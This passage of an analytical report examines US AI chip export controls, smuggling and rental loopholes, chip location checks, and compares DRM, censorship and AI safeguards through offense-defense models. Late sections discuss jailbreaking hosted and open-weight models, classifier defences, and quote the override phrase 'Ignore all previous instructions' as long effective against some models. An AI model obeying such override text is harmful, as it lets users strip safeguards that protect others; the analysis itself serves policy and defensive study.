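### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and the machines for making them |
| October 2023 | New limits end sales of the A800 and H800 |
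| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, a vital component of AI chips |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
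| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | BIS sets the conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied worldwide. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, it would have left allies free to buy chips, practically banned sales to countries of concern and limited quantities for everyone else. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to withdraw the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

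Nvidia's redesigned chips were circumventions, since the company built them to fit under limits that BIS intended to be effective. The H200 sales are different because the government decided to allow them. The limit for case-by-case approval is now a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the original threshold. Including H200s in a count of powerful chips reaching China would therefore confuse a change of policy with a failure of enforcement.

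### The rules now in force

BIS published its latest rule on 19 November 2026. Together with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on the H200, it leaves four main restrictions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and dozens of other countries. The list now includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
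- Exporters also need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world it wants the chips.
- BIS considers sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, the buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment.
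- Data centres anywhere outside the United States need a licence to give Chinese companies remote access to a large amount of computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. A Federal Register notice (2025) suspended a further restriction, on companies at least half owned by those on US blacklists, until 9 November 2026.

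### Smuggling

Smuggling grew quickly once the legal supply shrank. The think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. For 2024, CNAS (2025) gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6% of the capacity for running models. The range is wide because it comes from a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases.

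In 2025 the smuggling trade included Nvidia's newest products. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) analysed sales contracts and company filings and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Servers with eight B200s reportedly sold there for about 50% more than in the United States.

Court cases show how large individual smuggling operations can be. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas-based network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them relabelled with a fictitious company's name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), a firm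 in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The chief executive of Aperia, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, also faces charges and has pleaded not guilty.

An order that large from a little-known company should have been easy to question. Grunewald describes the same pattern in most of the alleged cases: an obscure buyer orders far more chips than it has any clear use for and gets them anyway. Some buyers hardly hide their purchases. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had apparently acquired directly.

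Inspections have not reliably found missing chips. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls, told a House committee that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other servers before an inspector arrived. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

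Estimates of the total differ greatly. Epoch AI added up public allegations and reached the equivalent, in computing power, of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that China had received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.1 million of them.

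The higher figure covers almost a year more, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private data. Their public evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China counts goods by where they were made, including ordinary servers that arrive through other countries. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000–450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary servers. These prices are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they can't establish a total of 1.5 gigawatts.

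### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if neither the chip's owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Stanciuc reported in August that a US agency had begun mapping such rentals after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them (*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

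Under the November rule, a data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that operators must add together the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

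Suppliers reacted within about two weeks. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. Rental companies have addresses, rely on lenders and need more chips, so a new rule can affect them much faster than it affects smugglers.

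Some gaps remain in the controls. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of 100 unconnected data centres, or 75,000 in total. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' questions. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

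### Buying weaker chips legally

Legal purchases were enough to train one of China's best-known models. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. H20s added less, at least for training, since a million of them have only about as much computing power as 150,000 H100s.

H200s could have a larger effect. If Nvidia sold a million of them in the United States, the cap would allow another 500,000 to go to China, and those would provide more computing power than all the diversions Epoch AI counted. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026. Megaspeed alone bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips, though over a longer period. The licence conditions may explain part of the shortfall, and so may China's government, which has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's permitted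 chips.

Supporters of selling H200 chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. That argument is stronger when Huawei has plenty of chips to sell, because otherwise each H200 mostly adds to China's total supply of AI chips.

### China's own chips

US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, was roughly comparable to the H100, so a full year's output would have equaled at most about 200,000 H100s. Some of these chips also depended on dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made in foreign factories. Each 910C uses two dies, and Huawei reportedly obtained more than two million from Taiwan's TSMC through an intermediary. BIS has since made it harder for unfamiliar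 designers to order such dies, and the November rule removed several of the remaining ways to do so.

China is expanding its chip production. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, estimated that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of dies for Huawei. But AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and China had almost no domestic supply of it in 2025. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines may therefore matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips, because they limit domestic production, which smuggling investigations can't stop.

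Domestic production would also be the most durable way around the controls, because BIS can close loopholes and arrest smugglers but can't undo a working Chinese chip industry. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to build one, although China's government had been trying to do so for years before 2022.

### Leakage and failure

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The table compares the main sources.

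| Source of chips | Best available figure | Share of 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, public allegations to the end of 2025 | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 11% |
| Smuggling, if 1.5 gigawatts is right | About 1.1 million | 39% |
| H200s sold under licence | 40,000 | 1.4% |
| Huawei's output in 2025 | At most about 200,000 | 7% |
| Smuggling and renting together, according to Grunewald | | Almost half |

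These shares are approximate because the estimates cover different periods. If the higher smuggling figure is right, the true total is probably above 2.8 million. Still, if close to half of China's AI computing power comes from smuggling and renting, the controls have serious gaps.

The export controls would have failed completely only if Chinese companies had as much computing power as they would have bought without the controls, and the evidence suggests they have less. If they could easily get enough chips despite the controls, buyers would not have paid 50% extra for smuggled servers, and Moonshot would not have had to turn away new subscribers in July. Even in 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips, more than three times CNAS's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China.

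The chip shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind, however. The best open-weight models, nearly all Chinese, trail the leading closed models by somewhere between two and eight months on general ability. The controls have limited China's chip supply more than they have limited what its best laboratories can build.

### Checking where a chip is

One way to reduce smuggling would be to make each chip prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

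distance to the chip ≤ (round-trip time × speed of light) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. Copying a serial number wouldn't help either, because a fake server would lack the key.

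A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion may have caused the delay. If a server in Malaysia takes 40 milliseconds to answer, someone still has to investigate the cause. Some legitimate customers also keep their chips off the internet for security.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company and location signals among the options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman also notes that the bill gives the government a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the copied serial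 numbers strongly support the point about inspections.

Nvidia's public and private positions seem to differ. In 2025 the company argued that building kill switches into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. It had also reportedly developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the time its messages took to arrive. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

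Congress may soon settle the matter. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including three chip bills in it (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). They include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December.

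### A chip in the buyer's hands

Engineers have proposed stronger measures than location checks. A chip could require a new digital licence after a certain amount of work and slow down or stop without one. Smuggled chips would then gradually become useless, much as DirecTV's old cards did when the company changed its signal. But this system would need a master key to sign licences, and anyone who obtained it could keep every smuggled chip running, as Sony's exposed key let people sign their own PlayStation 3 software.

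An AI chip that stayed secure for even half as long as the Xbox One game console would be nearly obsolete by the time anyone broke its security. But Microsoft did not design the console to stop someone with a chipmaker's laboratory, and a state-backed smuggler may have one.

The high value of AI chips may also justify a more expensive attack. Suppose it costs $50 million to develop a way of extracting a chip's key, and then $1,000 in labour for each chip. Across 10,000 chips, that is $6,000 each, which would have been too much for a console but may be acceptable for a chip that sells for $40,000 and earns its smuggler another $20,000. If the flaw is in permanent code, as it was on the first Nintendo Switches, Nvidia could not repair the chips it had already sold.

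A location check has an advantage over a console's copy protection because it doesn't have to make the chip unusable. It only has to show that chips are missing, after which Nvidia can refuse the buyer's next order and investigators can visit. Suppose a company has sent 5% of its 10,000 chips to China. An inspector who tests 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. To avoid detection, the company has to fake the locations of nearly all the missing chips.

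Location checks will do little about the chips already in China, and nothing about legal rentals or Huawei's production. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes simpler measures, such as certifying distributors and requiring the use of approved shippers who report to the government. These could start sooner and would not depend on keeping a secret inside hardware that the smuggler owns.

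### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. That is slightly less than DeepSeek used to train V3 on 2,048 H800s.

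This trend weakens any fixed limit. The largest rental the November rule allows without a license, 12 million TPP, can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. In practice, training might achieve 40% of that, or 3 × 10^17.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Training time at the rental limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months |
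| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 107 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days |

BIS could lower the limit each year, but that would restrict more and more ordinary customers. Limits on models have the same problem. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations. The rule's threshold would have missed them. The June order on Claude Fable 5 named the model instead of relying on a threshold.

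More computing power still gives its owner an advantage, because American companies can use the better algorithms too. Suppose both countries know the same methods, but one has ten times as much computing power for its largest model. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the other country needs about 15 months to reach the same ability (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years), and by then the leader has advanced further. A country with more chips can also run more AI agents and test more research ideas. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

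How much the controls achieve therefore depends on their aim. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, a lasting tenfold advantage in chips is valuable even though everyone's algorithms improve. If it wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of China's reach, the same advantage delays China by about 15 months, or less if there are leaks. On the same assumptions, if China doubled its computing power by smuggling and renting chips, it would shorten that delay by less than five months.

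## What decided the outcomes, and what more resources change

Attackers don't always have the advantage. The contests over films, games, censorship, AI models and chips ended differently, with some safeguards falling within hours of a release and one console's holding for more than a decade.

| Case | Who holds the protected thing | Can the defender repair it? | Time to first break | Who gets through | How fast its value fades | Claims supported |
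|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDs | Buyers | No | About 3 years | Anyone with a computer and some patience | Slowly | Existence, timing, reach |
| Blu-ray | Buyers | New discs only, after months | Under a year | No good figure | Slowly | Existence, timing |
| DirecTV | Viewers hold the card; the company controls the signal | Yes, by replacing cards | Old cards: almost at launch; new cards: none known after 2 years | No good figure | Within days, for most broadcasts | Existence, timing and cost, for old cards only |
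| Streaming | Viewers' devices | Future releases only | Often hours | Anyone who uses a piracy site | Slowly | Existence, timing, reach |
| Denuvo games | Buyers | Mostly for later games | Release day to never | Anyone willing to run a crack | Mostly within 12 weeks | Existence; timing in some years |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | Buyers | Everything except the boot ROM | Over 10 years | Almost nobody | Over several years | Existence |
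| Other consoles | Buyers | Software, but not boot code | Months to about 3 years | 3–5% of online Xbox 360 players in 2009 | Over several years | Existence, timing; cost as a machine ages |
| China's firewall | The state | Yes, quickly | About 10 weeks for the 2021 block | A low single-digit share of users | Varies; faster in a crisis | Existence, timing |
| Russia's VPN blocks | The state | Yes, quickly | Often days | About a third of people in 2025 | Varies | Existence, timing, some reach |
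| Iran's shutdowns | The state | Little left to repair | At once, by satellite | A tiny share | Within weeks | Existence, timing |
| Hosted AI models | The developer | Yes, in days or weeks | Minutes to weeks of expert work | Unknown | Months, for many abilities | Existence, timing |
| Open-weight models | Anyone | Only the developer's own copy | Soon after release | Anyone who can run the altered file | Months, for many abilities | Existence, timing, reach |
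| AI chips | Buyers | The rules, but not exported chips | Months | Up to half of China's AI computing power | Over a few years | Existence, timing, some reach |

The cost claim has the least support. It fits best when the defender has stopped changing the product, as with an ageing console or DirecTV's old cards. Denuvo became harder to defeat for several years and then much easier.

### Comparing similar cases

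Hackers got into both of Nintendo's recent consoles. An update fixed the Switch 2's flaw within three weeks, but early Switches will stay vulnerable for as long as they work because their flaw is in code that can't be changed. The ability to repair a safeguard can therefore matter a great deal, even when the attacker owns the machine.

Hosted and open-weight AI models use similar technology, but only the developer of a hosted model can repair every copy. That developer also sees failed attacks. Blu-ray's licensing body couldn't see SlySoft's attempts, and learned that SlySoft had a spare key only when SlySoft used it.

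DirecTV and streaming services can both cut off a compromised device. Cutting off devices worked better for DirecTV because most broadcasts lose their value quickly, while people may want a copied film for decades. Harmful answers from AI models also differ in how long they stay useful. Help with attacking a software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, but a correct method for making a pathogen stays correct.

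China and Russia can both change their filters quickly, yet VPN use seems to be far more common in Russia, where people were already used to foreign services. The two countries also differ in how they punish VPN users and how researchers count them, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The Beijing experiment is stronger evidence that demand matters, because Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen students free VPN access and few used it for foreign news.

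Few defenders publish what they spend, so the effect of money is harder to isolate. DirecTV spent tens of millions of dollars and made the pirates' research useless. Russia has budgeted far more, and many VPNs still work. Pirates facing a new DirecTV card had to learn how it worked from the beginning, whereas a VPN operator who loses a server can rent another cheaply. Spending seems to help defenders more when it destroys what attackers have learned than when it removes something they can easily replace.

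### Moving to a weaker target

Attackers can often avoid a strong safeguard by using a less protected route, which limits how much a defender gains from strengthening any single barrier. Suppose smuggling in a chip would cost a Chinese company an extra $20,000, and renting the same computing power abroad would cost an extra $5,000. Stricter policing that raises the cost of smuggling to $40,000 would make no difference to a company that can rent. Blocking the rental would raise the company's extra cost from $5,000 to $20,000, and stricter policing of smuggling would then affect it too.

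The same logic applies to jailbreaks, but a barrier can still be worth strengthening if the substitutes are worse. For example, open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most people had no affordable substitute for a VPN during Iran's shutdowns.

Substitution also makes the historical record harder to interpret. The Xbox One's protection lasted so long partly because pirates could get most of its games on PC. If the PC versions had been equally well protected, more people would have attacked the console. A safeguard can look strong because attackers went elsewhere, even though it did little to reduce piracy overall.

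Defenders can also offer substitutes for circumvention. Microsoft did this with developer mode on the Xbox One, and Anthropic did it by giving selected security teams a model with fewer safeguards.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts in the same proportion. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. With attacker effort *A* and defender effort *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with:

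zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 20 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
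| 5 | 5 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling both sides' efforts from 5 to 10 helps the attacker, but doubling them again leaves the attacker with no flaws to exploit. When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws. As they search more, the defender eventually finds every flaw the attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to building a wall along a border. Invaders can walk around half a wall, so the second half is worth far more than the first.

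The result holds only if a defender can stop attacks at any weak point it covers and can cover every weak point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 10% chance of missing and the defender fires one at every incoming missile, one missile in ten gets through. When both sides fire ten times as many, ten times as many get through.

Running an AI classifier may be more like missile defence than like searching for flaws. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and a classifier that misses a fixed share of attacks will miss more of them as attackers send more, even if the company pays to check every one. To prevent this, the company has to make each check more accurate or limit how often people can try. But many prompts exploit the same weakness, and training against one can stop the others. Nobody knows how many such weaknesses there are,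 but if there are only a few dozen, a defender might eventually defend against nearly all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better. If both find flaws in exactly the same order, a defender who works as hard as the attacker leaves no zero-days.

### A race for 20 flaws

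The outcome looks different if what matters is who finds each flaw first. Suppose a model has 20 flaws, both sides search at random, and the defender searches *k* times as fast as all the attackers together. Then:

chance that the defender finds every flaw first = (*k* ÷ (*k* + 1))^20

| Defender's speed relative to attackers | Chance of finding one flaw first | Chance of finding all 20 first | Flaws attackers find first, on average |
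|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | About 1 in a million | 10 |
| 9 times | 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 99 times | 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Doubling both sides' speed changes none of these figures, because the defender is still 9 or 99 times as fast as the attacker. Extra effort matters in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because they count the flaws after a fixed period. If that period ends on Friday, a flaw that the attacker finds on Monday and the defender finds on Tuesday doesn't count against the defender in their model, though it does in the race.

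The better measure depends on the harm. If one successful attack could be catastrophic, a day may be enough to do the damage, so the odds in the race are the better measure. If the harm grows with time, as with piracy or spying, faster work on both sides helps the defender even when those odds stay the same.

Suppose a defender finds flaws 9 times as fast as the attackers do and needs 30 days on average to find any particular flaw. Attackers find two of the 20 flaws first. If the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it, attackers can use each of those two for another 30 days on average, for a total of 60 flaw-days. If both sides double their speed, attackers still find two flaws first, but the total falls to 30 flaw-days.

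All of this assumes that the list of flaws stays the same, which is unlikely because AI companies release new models every few months. If a company releases five models, each with 20 new flaws, the defender has to win 100 races. A defender 99 times as fast as the attackers has a 37% chance of winning them all, compared with 82% for a single model. To get back to 82%, the defender would have to be about 500 times as fast as the attackers.

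New flaws can also cancel the benefit of working faster. If both sides double their speed but the software now has 40 flaws instead of 20, attackers find four first, and the total returns to 60 flaw-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders can gain decisively in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers add them.

### AI on both sides

In April 2026, Mozilla released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that an early version of Claude Mythos had found. An older Claude model had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite, and we are entering a world where we can finally ..." It says attackers used to benefit from flaws that only skilled people could find, because an attacker could spend months looking for one while the defender had to worry about all of them. That advantage shrinks if AI makes every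 flaw easy to find.

That is the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when defenders have covered nearly everything. But Mozilla adds in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that new flaws might then appear at least as fast as anyone can find them.

Anthropic says that the improvements that made Mythos better at fixing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them, and the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that it could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the end, as they did from fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, and attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now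 a standard defensive tool.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. That condition is hard to meet. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reported that projects had adopted 97 fixes. These were early figures, and many of the possible flaws may have been false alarms or minor. Still, Mozilla has a paid security team and can update Firefox directly, which many open-source projects can't match.

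Suppose a defender needs 10 days to find a flaw, 20 to check and fix it, and 60 to install the fix on users' machines. If AI makes finding flaws ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 90 days to 81. An attacker who needs 10 days to find the flaw and 5 to write an exploit could take 1.5 days instead of 15 if AI makes both steps ten times faster. Equal access to AI could therefore favour attackers for a while, even if it makes both sides equally good at finding flaws. Defenders would gain more from AI that also writes and tests fixes, and from automatic updates.

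### Proofs that rule out a kind of flaw

Defenders would not need to win every race if they could prove a type of flaw was absent. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked on the proofs with Theorem, a company that specialises in this kind of work. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length.

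The libraries already had fuzz tests, which check that the code doesn't crash on the inputs tried. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a program called Rocq checked it step by step. Rocq rejects any proof with a mistake in it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The project took a few weeks, whereas similar work used to take experts years.

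Within its conditions, such a proof ends the arms race over crashes, because no input crashes the program, however much an attacker spends looking for one. But the conditions are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes through 239 entry points to the libraries, on a simplified model of one type of computer. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, and they wouldn't stop a hardware attack like the one on the Xbox One, which worked even though the boot code had no known bugs.

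Proving that an AI model can't be jailbroken would be much harder. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) points out about another verification tool that people can verify a property only if they have first specified it. "The program does not crash" has an exact meaning, but "the answer does not help anyone build a weapon" depends on what the reader knows and wants. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, similarly argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove.

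Proofs could still help with the ordinary software around a model. A developer might prove that no answer reaches a user without passing through the classifier, or that a banned account can't send requests. Those proofs would rule out some attacks, but they wouldn't show that the classifier recognises every dangerous answer.

Williams-King and colleagues suggest a more radical remedy, redesign instead of patching, based on the history of memory errors. These errors let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory and account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Decades of patches for the programming languages C and C++ did not end them, but languages such as Rust prevent most of them by design. Language models have a similar weakness, because a prompt can contain material to work on and instructions to follow, with no firm boundary between them. The phrase "Ignore all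 previous instructions" reportedly kept working against OpenAI's models for 22 months. Researchers have not yet found a language model design that prevents this weakness the way Rust prevents most memory errors.

### The RSA records

AI has also reduced the resources needed to attack encryption. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. The record for factoring such a number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis (2026, *RSA-896*) published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Claude's help on 19 September.

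According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running continuously for ten days. Claude did not discover a new mathematical method. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use.

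Most current systems use 2048-bit keys. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that breaking one would be about 35 billion times as hard as breaking the 896-bit number, which implies roughly a trillion GPU-years. If AI reduced the computation needed by another factor of a thousand, the attack would still take roughly a billion GPU-years. The defender's work grows far more slowly as keys get longer. By the usual rule that the computation needed to use a private key rises with the cube of its length, a 2048-bit key needs only about 12 times as much as an 896-bit one.

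Better attacks don't always favour the attacker, because a defender can sometimes do a little more computation and force the attacker to do vastly more. Lengthening an encryption key does this, though the estimate for 2048-bit keys assumes that nobody finds a much better way of factoring, which AI might also help with. If someone did, anyone who had saved an encrypted message could read it, and the sender couldn't protect that copy. AI safeguards have no known equivalent of a longer key. Doubling the size of a classifier may catch more jailbreaks, but there is no reason to think it would make them billions of times harder to find.

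### Where films and consoles are poor guides to AI

DRM is in some ways the wrong comparison for a hosted AI model, because the model's users never hold a copy they can study in private for years, as a film's buyer can with a disc. This is a strong objection to predicting that hosted models' safeguards will fail because DVD copy protection did. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which users can download.

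DRM attackers also knew they had succeeded when the film played or the game started. A person who tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon may not be able to tell whether the explanation is correct, and testing it could be difficult and dangerous. However, jailbroken models seemed to lose little accuracy in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Other differences make the older record too encouraging for defenders. Microsoft could require a signature on every console program because it knew in advance which programs it had approved. AI companies want their models to answer questions nobody has asked before, so they have to judge each request by its meaning.

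AI developers also have different incentives from game publishers. A publisher loses its own sales when Denuvo fails, and can compare that loss with the price of protection. If an AI model helps a criminal, most of the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers. A developer may therefore spend too little on safeguards even when better ones are available, which would help explain why some companies have left weaknesses that competitors already know how to prevent. Laws and government pressure can change that decision, as Anthropic found in June.

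The number of interested attackers probably differs as well. Millions of people wanted free films and games, and the crackers who supplied them became famous. Far fewer people want to build a biological weapon, which should mean fewer serious attempts. But plenty of people jailbreak AI models for fun, research or prize money, and a dangerous person needs only one of them to publish a working method.

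People also did nearly all the searching for flaws in the older contests. The Xbox One took twelve years to break fully, and that time depended on how many skilled researchers wanted to attack it and how fast they could work. AI coding agents can now do part of that work for both sides, so future breaks and repairs may come much sooner. Sony released four PlayStation 5 firmware updates in six weeks, which may be a better guide to that pace than anything from the DVD era.
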